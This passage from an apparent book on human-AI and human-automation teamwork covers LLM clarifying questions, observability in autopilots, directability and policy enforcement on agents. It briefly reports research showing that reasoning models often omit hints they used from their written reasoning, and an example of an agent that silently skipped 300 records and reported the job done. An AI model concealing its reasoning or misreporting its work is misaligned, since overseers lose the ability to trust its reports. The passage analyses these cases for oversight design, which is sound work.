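A language model can ask about almost anything, including a misunderstanding that no designer foresaw, whereas the autopilot that deleted the altitude limits could not ask the pilots whether they still wanted those limits. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often models ask, and whether a person and a model understand each other better as they work together. Models change quickly, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

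### How often models ask

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the message instead. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and messages that only acknowledged the other person. GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these. In the emotional support conversations, about 3% of people's messages contained a clarifying question, and none of GPT-3.5's did.

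Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions made it ask follow-up questions in 42% of its support messages, compared with 28% for people. Its timing was better than this gap suggests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with people about when to ask a follow-up question was 0.26, while agreement between two people was only 0.36. But it asked few clarifying questions, and its agreement with people about when to ask them was slightly below chance.

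Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real conversations with OpenAI models of the time. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%, and users made follow-up requests almost 16 times as often as the models. Users and models had different roles in these conversations, which may explain part of the difference. In another set of conversations, where a person played the assistant, the assistant also clarified in only 2% of turns.

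A clearer difference was how often users had to correct misunderstandings. They did so in 18% of their turns with a model and 3% of their turns with a human assistant, although the tasks were not identical. In one set of logs, users were also more likely to correct or rephrase something if they had done so in their previous turn, with the chance rising from 12% to 30%.

The same researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests, some clear and some vague, such as pasted code with no instruction. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and other models from 2024 and early 2025. The models rightly asked no questions on 96% of the clear requests, but asked the appropriate kind of question on only 2% of the others. With a forecasting program to tell it when to ask, a small Llama model scored 54% overall, compared with an average of 23% for the unaided models.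 Some of that gain was to be expected because a similar program had chosen the test requests.

### A puzzle with GPT-4.1

A question helps only if the answer changes what happens next, so in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1 by text. A Helper could see a pattern of four pieces, and a Worker had to find those pieces among 24 and recreate the pattern. The person was the Helper in half the pairs and the Worker in the rest. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same four pieces in new arrangements, so it was worth agreeing on names for the pieces. In half the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's board with each message from the Worker.

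Pairs with this shared view produced significantly more exact solutions. Accuracy did not improve reliably over the four puzzles in either condition. The number of words did not differ significantly between conditions, although in earlier experiments pairs of people had talked more when they could not see the work. With only 20 people in each condition, Poelitz and colleagues could have missed a modest effect.

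**Shared references** hardly developed. Most of the phrases for the pieces came only from GPT-4.1, which kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" where a person would write "the checkerboard". The number of phrases that both parties used fell over the trials. Some people adopted one convention from the model. When GPT-4.1 was the Worker, it mentioned the identification numbers in the code that moved the pieces, and some Helpers began giving instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". These instructions were short to type but probably not much less work, because the Helpers had to look up or remember the numbers.

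With a shared view, clarification became rarer, as it should when two parties come to understand each other. But the Helpers still made frequent repairs, which suggests that they were spotting mistakes on the board and fixing them one at a time. Without a shared view, the pairs clarified and repaired less, although they needed to do so more. A possible reason appears in the logs, where one person asked whether a piece was in the right place, and GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the board and moved on to the next instruction.

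Repairs did not always last. One Helper told GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model placed the same piece without rotating it, and the Helper had to repeat the correction.

The experiment did not pair people with each other. The researchers instead compared their results with older studies. Some of those studies used spoken conversation, so part of the difference may come from typing.

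### GPT-5 and its successors

Other researchers did include human pairs. In a reference game, a director describes an odd figure that has no ordinary name, and a matcher tries to pick it out from a set. Two people who play repeatedly usually begin with a long description and end with a short name. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe the same ten figures five times, taking turns as director. The researchers collected their GPT-5 results in October 2025.

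| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy by the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

GPT-5 could evidently settle on descriptions that worked, but it was much better at this with a copy of itself than with a person. One reason may be that people and the model described the figures differently. Pairs of people mostly used comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while pairs of GPT-5 copies mostly listed triangles and angles. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short comparisons. Pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 then wrote messages as short as those of human pairs and became slightly more accurate, but they were still much less accurate than human pairs.

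Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, used pictures of baskets and let the partners talk freely. Each director described 12 baskets in each of four rounds. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 was the director and a person the matcher, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, or added new details to a description that had already worked. Some people tried asking it questions, without success, and gave up.

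Zeng and colleagues had turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning to keep the conversation quick, which may have affected the results. Two copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77% without reasoning, but stayed between 83% and 100% with it. Each of these extra conditions was run only once or twice. The researchers also ran GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 once or twice each, and found no steady improvement there either.

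### Why models ask so little

The best-supported explanation is that developers commonly train models on people's preferences between two possible replies, and people tend to prefer a reply that answers straight away to one that asks a question. Shaikh and colleagues (2023) trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at intervals. The more preference training it received, the less its grounding acts matched people's. In the preference data, 14% of the preferred replies contained a question, versus 18% of the rejected ones.

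Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tried rewarding a reply for what it leads to. During training, another model (GPT-4o-mini) plays a user with a goal and continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reply's score is the average value of the resulting conversations:

*MR*(*m*) = E[*R*(*t* + *m* + *f*, *g*)]

Here *t* is the conversation so far, *m* is the reply, *f* is a simulated continuation and *g* is the user's goal. *R* is task success plus a rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. A clarifying question can now score highly if it leads to a better answer, even though it doesn't complete the task itself.

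Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, the share of working code rose from 11% to 13%, and a score for how closely a document matched its target rose from 35.0 to 36.8. Their headline average gain of 18.5% is relative; the absolute gains are about two to four points. All the conversations were with simulated users.

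The researchers also had 201 people write a document with one of three versions of the model. Reported satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the newly trained version, and people finished 10.4% sooner than with the original Llama. But the training also made the model ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. One user complained of having to repeat information.

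Lost context is another possible cause. In the basket experiment, GPT-5.2 had the earlier conversation but not the earlier pictures, so it could read what it had called a basket but couldn't see which basket it had meant. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) later gave pairs of models the pictures as well, and the pairs stayed accurate over five rounds. They also changed other parts of the set-up, but the missing pictures probably caused some of the earlier decline.

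People may also do less repair when they think their partner is a machine, a finding Poelitz and colleagues cite from Corti and Gillespie (2016). The effect of this belief is hard to separate from that of experience, because the people working with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 asked questions at first and stopped when the answers did not help. Belief cannot easily explain the results with GPT-5. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, 59% of the people playing with the model that used short comparisons thought it was human, yet their pairs were still less accurate than human pairs. But the players could not discuss a description before choosing, so the experiment does not show whether belief affects repair.

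### Common ground or only its wording

Prompting can make a model sound as if it has common ground. In their June 2026 experiment, Zeng and colleagues ran 40 basket games between two copies of GPT-5.2 or two copies of GPT-5.5. When they told GPT-5.5 to be informative but concise, it used about 710 words a round and barely shortened its descriptions. When they explicitly told it to use fewer words in later rounds, it used 76% fewer. It settled on labels such as "bunny red eye" and repeated them exactly, with an accuracy of 97.5%.

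Those labels look like the ones people invent. In the earlier basket experiment, one human pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent". But the pair could shorten the name because each person had evidence that the other knew which basket it meant, while GPT-5.5 shortened its labels because the instructions told it to. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of asking for brevity. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained models on examples of people shortening their descriptions. The models improved considerably but did not reach the human level. Their improvement does not show that they keep track of what a partner knows.

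Changing the matcher could show whether a director relies on common ground or has only learned to make each description shorter than the last. After a director and a matcher have agreed on "scary rodent", the experimenter could bring in a new matcher who has seen none of the earlier rounds, and tell the director so. A director who relies on common ground should go back to a full description, then shorten it again once the new matcher has understood. If the original matcher returns, "scary rodent" should be enough. A director that has only learned to shorten descriptions will give the new matcher the short name. The director has the same record of the game with either matcher, so only what the partners share differs. The instructions must not mention the length of descriptions, or the test will again measure whether the director follows instructions.

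Another test is whether a correction affects later actions. A Worker that has learned to rotate a piece should rotate it in the next puzzle without a reminder, but GPT-4.1 failed to do so. This is a weaker test of common ground, because a program that stored every correction could pass it without distinguishing between partners. Passing it might still be enough for an employer who only needs the piece rotated correctly.

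### Keeping a shared record

Work with AI agents can last for months and involve several people, so some researchers want people and agents to share a written record. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record of the user's goals, from small tasks to broad aims. Users often discover what they want only as they work, so the record would have to change as their goals do. It could save users from explaining the same background in every conversation.

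Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, describe how such records worked in three teams, one of them their own. A scientific team kept its notes, definitions and specifications in a shared store that its agents could read. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team structured questions one at a time. Three people gave three different answers to one question, and had not realised that they disagreed. The team settled such points by talking, but did not record much of the reasoning in the store, so neither the agents nor absent colleagues could use it.

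Lindley's own team, by contrast, had too much material. It had stored 186 meeting transcripts alongside files of goals and plans. Agents consulted the goal files first, but people often changed their minds in meetings or while revising a draft, and nobody updated the files. An agent could keep following a written goal after the team had dropped it.

The researchers suggest that a record should show whether a goal is still current, who accepts it and whether anyone has checked the evidence behind it. They also suggest that a system should prompt people to look again before a step that would be hard to undo, or when work passes to someone else. They developed these ideas from interviews, observation and their own experience, and had not yet tested them.

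Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and others of a simpler kind of record, the context file, which tells a coding agent about the project it is working on. The files made the agents more expensive to run and did not generally help them complete their tasks. The study measured the agents' results, not what people and agents understood about each other, so a shared record might still help a team coordinate. But a team that adopts one should expect to spend time keeping it up to date, and should count that time as part of the work of coordinating.

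## Observability and predictability

A shared record can show people what an AI agent is supposed to be doing, but not what it is doing now. Christoffersen and Woods used "observability" to mean feedback that gives people insight into a process. Making data available is not enough, because someone still has to find the data, read it and work out what it means. When the cockpit software deleted the altitude limits after a change of runway, pilots could in principle have inferred this from the two indications that had vanished from the displays, but few did so in time.

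### Silent compensation

If ice builds up more on one wing than on the other, the wing with more ice loses more lift and the aircraft tends to roll. An autopilot corrects for this by holding the controls over to one side, and further over as the ice thickens. The aircraft keeps flying straight, so the crew sees nothing wrong. Eventually the autopilot reaches the limit of what it can correct, and the pilots have to take over an aircraft that is suddenly hard to control. Klein and colleagues call this a bumpy transfer of control and report that the general problem has contributed to several incidents and accidents. An engine that slowly loses power can cause the same problem.

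A pilot flying by hand who had to hold the wheel over would probably say so, and a colleague could see it anyway. An autopilot's effort is hidden unless designers display it. Klein and colleagues wanted automation to signal when it is having difficulty and when it is approaching the limits of its authority.

Christoffersen and Woods said that a display should show events and changes as well as the current state, help people anticipate what comes next, and present patterns that they can take in at a glance. The table applies these requirements to an invented autopilot display. The autopilot can turn the control wheel up to 30 degrees, and ice is forcing it to add two degrees a minute.

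| Demand | Before redesign | After redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Events and changes | The current wheel angle, "14 R" | A line showing the angle over the past 20 minutes, with a mark where it began to climb |
| What comes next | Nothing, so the pilot has to remember earlier readings and know the limit | The line continued to the limit, which it will reach in eight minutes at this rate |
| Patterns at a glance | One number among many | A bar that grows from the centre towards a marked limit |

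The original display already showed the crucial number. A pilot who wrote down "14 R" every minute could have drawn the line by hand, but one with no reason to suspect ice would not have done this.

Sometimes the important information is how two measurements change together. EUROCONTROL's *Patterns in How People Think and Work* describes doctors watching a patient's blood pressure rise while the pulse fell. Together these suggested a Cushing reflex, which calls for different treatment from high blood pressure or a slow pulse alone. This pattern is easier to see as two lines moving apart on a graph than as two changing numbers. Doctors got better at recognising it with experience, so a good display does not remove the need for training.

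### Why a fixed alarm is not enough

An alarm that sounds when the wheel passes a certain angle could reveal silent compensation, but a lower threshold gives both earlier warning and more false alarms. Suppose that turbulence often makes the autopilot turn the wheel 15 degrees for a few seconds. An alarm set at 12 degrees would warn of the ice after six minutes, leaving the crew nine minutes to prepare, but it would also sound on every bumpy flight. An alarm set at 27 degrees would not sound in that turbulence, but it would leave the crew only a minute and a half.

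Moving the threshold trades one problem for the other, as it did with the monitor of 10,000 readings. An alarm based on the average angle over two minutes would do better, because gusts push the aircraft both ways and ice pushes it steadily in one direction. But the alarm would also have to account for what the crew knows, because 10 degrees of steady correction means something different to a crew that has already shut down an engine and expects the aircraft to pull to one side.

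Some designers tried a sound that played whenever the automation was active. Users generally removed it because it was a nuisance, according to Klein and colleagues, who considered touch more promising. Nadine Sarter and her colleagues had developed signals that pilots could feel, which let them stay loosely aware of what the automation was doing without interrupting their other work. Pilots could then focus only on activity that seemed unusual for the situation.

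### Three other meanings

Engineers use "observability" in ways that do not require anyone to understand what they see. In control theory, a system is observable if its complete internal state can be calculated from its outputs over some period. Suppose the state *x* consists of *n* quantities and changes according to d*x*/d*t* = *Ax*, while the sensors measure *y* = *Cx*. The system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking *C*, *CA*, …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*.

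For a cart rolling at constant speed, the state is its position and speed. A position sensor is enough to determine both, because the change between readings gives the speed. In the notation above, *C* = (1, 0) and *CA* = (0, 1), so the rank is 2. A speedometer alone cannot determine the position because it doesn't show where the cart started. In that case *C* = (0, 1) and *CA* = (0, 0), so the rank is only 1. A screen that listed the position to six decimal places ten times a second would meet the mathematical condition, but hardly anyone could work out the speed from it.

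*Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems* (2020) adapts the mathematics to people by treating the choice of what to display as a choice of sensors. The display has to reveal only enough of the state for the user to follow and anticipate the part that matters to the task, and the user leaves the rest to the automation. The method assumes that the user can make sense of whatever the display presents, whereas Christoffersen and Woods thought designers had to work to make that possible.

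Software engineers took the term "observability" from control theory, as IBM's *What is business observability?* explains. Bailey, Wright and Boyette, in *Observability, insights, and automation*, define it as how well an operations team can understand a system's internal condition from its external outputs. They call a system highly observable if it puts out enough data for this. Because that is a condition on the data, a service that writes a million log lines an hour could meet it while the engineer on call has no idea what is wrong. According to the blog post *Why you can’t buy an observability solution off the shelf* (2023), every observability tool contains an implicit model of how people perceive and think, but the post's author had never seen one refer explicitly to cognitive systems engineering.

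Explaining a single output is different from showing what a system is doing or will do next. A diagnostic program might give an excellent reason for each diagnosis and still leave the doctor unable to tell which test it will request next, or whether it has few hypotheses left. Conversely, *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) presents software agents that let a user follow their work without learning why they chose it. The agents are built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and they display which intentions are pending or active and how far each has progressed. The paper acknowledges that the reason is sometimes more important than the progress, and that its progress estimates are rough because steps take different amounts of time.

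### Predictability and the runway change

Predictability is how well one party can anticipate what another will do. Klein and colleagues include in this how long an action will take and how difficult it will be. People predict their colleagues' actions partly by imagining themselves in the same position, which is much less useful with a machine. People also draw conclusions from what a colleague does not do. If a copilot who always calls out an unstable approach says nothing, the captain can infer that the approach is stable.

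In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) studied pilots in simulations of complete flights on the Airbus A320, then one of the most advanced airliners. The pilots who lost their altitude limits had expected the automation to behave like a colleague. Only two of the 18 pilots intervened in time.

Either predictability or observability could have prevented this. Pilots could have entered the limits again if they had known that changing the runway erased them, or if the display had shown the deletion when it happened. Twelve pilots did notice the deletion, but too late, so a display has to show such a change promptly.

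Sarter and Woods concluded that mode errors and automation surprises still occurred on these aircraft. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the automation did more by itself and its parts were more closely linked. All the pilots flew with the same displays, so the experiment cannot show how many of them a better display would have helped. It also does not measure how often such surprises happen on ordinary flights, because the researchers chose the situations.

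### The price of adapting

A machine that adapts to its circumstances is usually harder to predict. One autopilot might always begin its descent 100 miles from the airport, while another chooses the starting point according to the wind. The second would save fuel on most days, but if it has not started down at 90 miles, the pilot cannot easily tell whether it is allowing for the wind or has lost an instruction. With the first, the same delay would be clear evidence of a fault. A fixed rule makes normal behaviour easier to plan around and errors easier to notice.

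A machine that learns is even harder to predict, because the pilot's experience of it goes out of date. SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a report from a European aviation project, distinguishes automatic systems, which repeat predefined actions, from autonomous ones, which learn from feedback and so behave less deterministically over time.

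One compromise is to let the machine adapt within limits. Klein and colleagues describe "policies", rules that people set and a separate program enforces, so that they constrain even a faulty agent. A policy might forbid the autopilot to descend below the altitude that air traffic control has cleared. The pilot would then know where the descent had to stop, though still not when it would start. Some researchers have proposed policies that adjust themselves as circumstances change, which brings back some of the unpredictability.

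Designers can also use observability to make up for some of the lost predictability. If the adaptive autopilot displays "descent delayed by headwind, starting at 82 miles", the pilot can plan around it almost as well as around a fixed rule. This works only if the autopilot sets its plan early enough for the pilot to use it. Reading the display also takes some of the pilot's attention on every flight, whereas a fixed rule takes none once the pilot has learned it.

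### Experiments on showing more

Researchers usually use the term transparency for how much of a machine's reasoning people can see. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports a well-known experiment that varied it. Participants sent uncrewed vehicles on missions, and an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed the plans, the middle level added the agent's reasoning, and the highest also showed its uncertainty. The first-choice plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because the agent lacked information such as what the commander wanted.

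Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as it showed them more, and neither their workload nor their response times increased. This is encouraging, but people have good reason to read the reasoning of an agent that is wrong three times in eight, and may stop reading it if the agent is wrong only once in 200 missions. The mistakes were also ones that participants could catch by comparing the reasoning with facts the agent didn't have.

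In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, first published in 2022, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 controlled experiments. They found a general trend in favour of transparency. When people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised its work, transparency looked promising for improving their awareness and performance without adding to their mental workload. They did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored. Results also varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display.

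AI agents based on language models can show users their plans in ordinary sentences. He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested this with 248 people in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025). An agent wrote a step-by-step plan for everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment, and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied how much users took part in planning and execution. The agent could work well when the plan was good and users took part where necessary during execution, but users easily misjudged it when a poor plan looked plausible. Users can see what the agent intends by reading its plan, but they still need to know enough about the task to recognise a missing step.

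Activity logs show what an agent has done so far, but they quickly become too long to read. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, also from 2025, Epperson and colleagues interviewed five developers of agent teams, who had trouble finding errors in long exchanges between agents. The researchers then built a tool with a visual overview of the messages, where a developer can edit an earlier message and rerun the agents from there. Their 14 test users found these resets particularly useful. The study was small and concerned people who build agents, so it is unclear how well ordinary users would manage with such a log.

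### Too much to look at

The most common objection to making automation more observable is that people are already overloaded and cannot use more displays. Klein and colleagues partly agreed, warning that a partner who sends many low-level messages is as unhelpful as one who works in silence.

However, the amount of data on a screen is a poor guide to how hard the screen is to read. EUROCONTROL's paper shows a classic perception task in which people look for the odd line out in a set. If the same extra lines are added to every item and combine with the originals into shapes, the odd one stands out immediately, even though there is more to look at. The redesigned autopilot display likewise contains far more data than "14 R" and takes less effort to interpret.

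Practised operators can also monitor a great deal. Flight controllers for the International Space Station typically work with four to six monitors each, according to *Visualization Was Here* (2025). Most of their displays are simple tables, line graphs, text logs and coloured status indicators. Controllers regularly scan them for small departures from what they expect, and how well this works depends partly on how they have arranged the displays. These controllers are specialists whose job is to watch, and a nurse with six patients could not work this way.

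When people have less time, a program can choose what to show them. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013) proposes calculating how much a piece of information is likely to improve the user's decision and weighing this against the drawbacks of displaying it. A monitor could show a stable core of data and add details only when they might change what the operator does. The choice depends on the program's model of the situation, so the program could hide a crucial reading in an emergency nobody had modelled. The paper also suggests the more cautious option of leaving everything visible and highlighting the most valuable items.

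The timing of information matters as well as the amount. Klein and colleagues describe how controllers at NASA's mission control listened to a colleague's voice channel to judge how busy that person was before making contact, which reduced unnecessary interruptions. A machine that cannot tell when a person is busy should probably put routine information where the person can look for it later.

### Limits the machine does not know

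A machine can't report a limit it can't detect. The flight-planning program that sent pilots between two storms treated the forecast as certain, so displaying the program's confidence would only have reassured them. Klein and colleagues considered agents dangerous partly because they couldn't recognize the limits of their own competence.

Designers can avoid part of this problem by displaying facts that require no self-assessment. The autopilot's display can show that the wheel is 14 degrees to the right and moving further, even if the autopilot has not detected ice or any other problem. The flight planner could have permanently displayed a note that it assumed the forecast was correct, because its designers knew this even though the program did not represent it. The pilots could then have applied their own knowledge of how storms grow.

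Neither remedy helps with an assumption that the designers also failed to notice. Modern software has many such assumptions because it relies on layers of services that other companies run. Woods (2025) used the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 to show how one breakdown can disable services that seem unrelated. An agent's plan might depend on such a service even if the plan doesn't list it.

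### Reasons that may not be the real ones

The BDI agents display the same intentions they use to select their actions, so the display is accurate as long as the software works correctly. A language model's account of its reasoning is text the model generates, and it may leave out something that influenced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and checked whether models that evidently used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but a supervisor cannot assume that the reasoning on the screen is complete.

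Written reasoning can still be useful because users can correct wrong assumptions in it, such as a mistaken date. The risk is that they will treat an unobjectionable explanation as evidence that nothing else was going on.

A record of actions is more reliable if the agent does not write it. In the earlier example, an agent moved a shop's customer records overnight, skipped 300 that would not convert and reported that the job was done. Its plan would have looked fine, and its summary might have too. If the new database keeps its own log of every record it receives, a simple program can compare that log with the old database and list the missing customers. The developer would have the list before the shop opened, though it would not show why the agent skipped them.

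## Directability

The list of missing customers lets the developer repair the job in the morning. If she had noticed the problem during the night, she would have wanted to tell the agent to deal with those records before continuing. Directability is how easily people can change what a machine is doing as conditions and priorities change. Christoffersen and Woods wanted users to be able to do this fluently whenever they see a need to intervene.

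Klein and colleagues used "directability" only for deliberate attempts to change what a partner does. If a relay runner sees that her teammate is tired and starts more slowly, she is adapting to him, but if she shouts to him to hold the baton higher, she is directing him.

### More than an off switch

Suppose the shop's manager announces a sale starting at midnight, and the agent must not touch the orders until the rush ends at two. The developer could stop the agent, but this would leave half the records in each database. She could take over, but she would first have to work out how far the agent had got. If she had told it to ask before every batch, she could refuse the batches that contain orders. But the 200 approvals, at half a minute each, would take her 100 minutes.

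A machine is directable if a person can change part of what it does when they see the need, without more effort than the change is worth. For example, a person may want an agent to leave the orders until two o'clock and carry on with everything else. An agent that accepts messages may still not be directable. If it reads them only between batches, and the current batch contains all the orders, it will process the orders before it reads the instruction.

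An off switch is still necessary, because sometimes a person can see that something is wrong but not what to change.

### Ways of giving direction

Most agent software around 2000 either left people no way to intervene or needed them at every step. Myers and Morley (2001), in *Directing Agent Communities*, described a framework for the cases in between. In their prototype, one person supervised simulated trucks and helicopters that gathered information after a hurricane. Each vehicle's agent could do its job alone, deciding whether to respond to an event, which plan to use, and details such as where to set up a base. Supervisors could influence these decisions or keep some for themselves, for example by requiring an agent to ask before it abandoned an important survey, but agents were otherwise free to act.

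The table gives four ways to direct such agents. The second and third examples come from Myers and Morley, and the others are invented.

| Means | Example | What the agents still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Change a goal | Survey the port instead of the airport | Which vehicle goes, and by what route |
| Add a constraint | Keep two helicopters in reserve for evacuations | What the other helicopters do |
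| Edit a plan | Contact aid organisations on the west coast before sending vehicles there | How to carry out each step |
| Set a policy | No truck may enter the flooded area | Everything else |

A constraint can stay in force after it is no longer needed. If nobody cancels the helicopter reserve after the last evacuation, two helicopters will sit idle. Directions can also conflict. If only a helicopter can reach the port and only the two in reserve are left, the agent cannot survey the port and keep both in reserve. It has to tell the supervisor, who can choose between the survey and the reserve. This is a simple case of goal negotiation, one of the ten challenges.

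Myers and Morley described what a supervisor should be able to say but left the design of the interface for later. Their prototype did not yet handle rules for the whole group, such as keeping two trucks within 15 miles of headquarters. No truck can follow that rule without knowing where the others are.

### Policies that need no cooperation

A policy constrains an agent without relying on the agent to understand and follow it, because a separate program enforces it. In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services*, Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues explained how this works in KAoS, a set of software services they developed for managing agents. When an agent tries to do something, the enforcement software checks who is acting, what the action is and what it affects, and blocks the action if a policy forbids it. One policy, from a military experiment, prevented members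 of a headquarters from sending unencrypted messages to anyone outside it.

The agents do not have to agree to a policy or even know it exists. An administrator can change it while they are running, without rewriting their code. Policies can also require an action, such as sending an hourly report, but this is harder to enforce from outside. Blocking a message takes no help from the agent that wrote it, but someone or something has to write the report.

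Policies sometimes contradict each other. Suppose one bars trucks from the flooded area, and a less important one requires every vehicle to respond to medical emergencies anywhere. KAoS finds the cases that both policies cover and removes them from the less important one. If *V* is the set of vehicles, *T* the trucks, *P* all places and *F* the flooded area, the second policy now covers

(*V* ∖ *T*) × *P* together with *T* × (*P* ∖ *F*)

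Under the resolved rules, other vehicles must respond anywhere, and trucks must respond outside the flooded area. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the help for a patient in the flooded area whom only a truck could reach. An administrator should therefore review the software's output even when it has resolved the conflict correctly.

In *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*, Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) separated what an agent can do from what it may do. They compared giving an unsophisticated agent too much freedom to leaving a child alone in rush-hour traffic, but warned that too many constraints would waste a capable agent's abilities. Policies cover only the kinds of action that somebody has described to the software, so an agent forbidden to delete a file might still overwrite it with blanks.

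An agent built on a language model may misread a constraint in its prompt, such as "do not change the orders", or lose track of it during a long job. A policy that withdraws the agent's permission to write to the orders table works regardless of what the agent has understood.

### Stating the intent

When a plan fails in a way nobody foresaw, the person carrying it out needs to know what it was for. Army commanders therefore include a statement of intent in their orders. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, studied how well these statements worked in the US Army. Earlier research in nuclear plants had found that some operators followed a procedure that no longer fitted the situation, while others departed from it without knowing enough to achieve its purpose. A statement of intent should help with both errors.

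A commander has to decide how much freedom to give each unit. If an opponent has ten possible moves and a unit can make only one reply, there may be ten different outcomes. If the unit can choose between two replies, it could reduce these to five. But units with complete freedom may fail to help each other. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, commanders had so much independence that one brigade watched while two others fought for an objective.

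Shattuck and Woods worked with four battalion commanders, each with four company commanders. The battalion commanders issued orders with a statement of intent, and the company commanders wrote their own orders and presented them to their superiors. An investigator then invented two unexpected situations for each battalion. In one, a company could not complete its mission but could still serve the larger aim. In the other, it succeeded unexpectedly and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they would expect their subordinates to do. They then watched recordings of the subordinates thinking aloud about the same situations and judged whether the decisions matched.

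The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 decisions (53%). Shattuck and Woods counted only 11 (34%). They excluded three that matched by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation, and three that were substantially different but that the battalion commander had accepted for being along the right lines.

The successful company commanders first established where friendly and enemy forces were, then referred to the orders and the intent. Most of the others did not mention the intent. One planned a response that his unit had no time to complete, and a few would not act without more information. Some kept to their assigned mission even when an event nearby threatened the larger aim. Length of service under the same battalion commander, which ranged from a week to 21 months, made no obvious difference.

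The 34% measures agreement, and a company commander who disagreed may sometimes have had the better idea. The researchers also chose situations in which the plan no longer worked, and they had no comparison group without a statement of intent, so the study does not show how much the statements helped. Still, these officers shared an army's training and had gone over the orders together, so a developer who adds one sentence of purpose to an agent's instructions should not expect much closer agreement.

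She could still borrow part of the method. Before the agent starts, she can describe two situations that her instructions do not cover, such as the new database running out of space, and ask the agent what it would do. If an answer is bad, she can see what to add to her instructions, although the agent may not act on its answer even when it is good.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. The first was a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, and the second an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described both flights in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), using the preliminary accident reports.

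The aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The left sensor wrongly read about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight.

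The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The wheels beside the pilots, which turn with the stabiliser, would have moved, and the column became heavier. The Lion Air pilots had little to help them trace these signs to one cause, because their manual and training did not mention MCAS. Boeing had meant all these aircraft to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but by mistake the software displayed the alert only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not.

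**What they could change.** The crews had four ways to oppose the movement:

| Action | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pull back the column | Raised the nose with another control surface | MCAS could keep moving the stabiliser |
| Press the electric trim switches | Stopped or reversed the stabiliser | MCAS could move it again five seconds later |
| Extend the flaps | Kept MCAS from operating | MCAS could operate again once the flaps were up |
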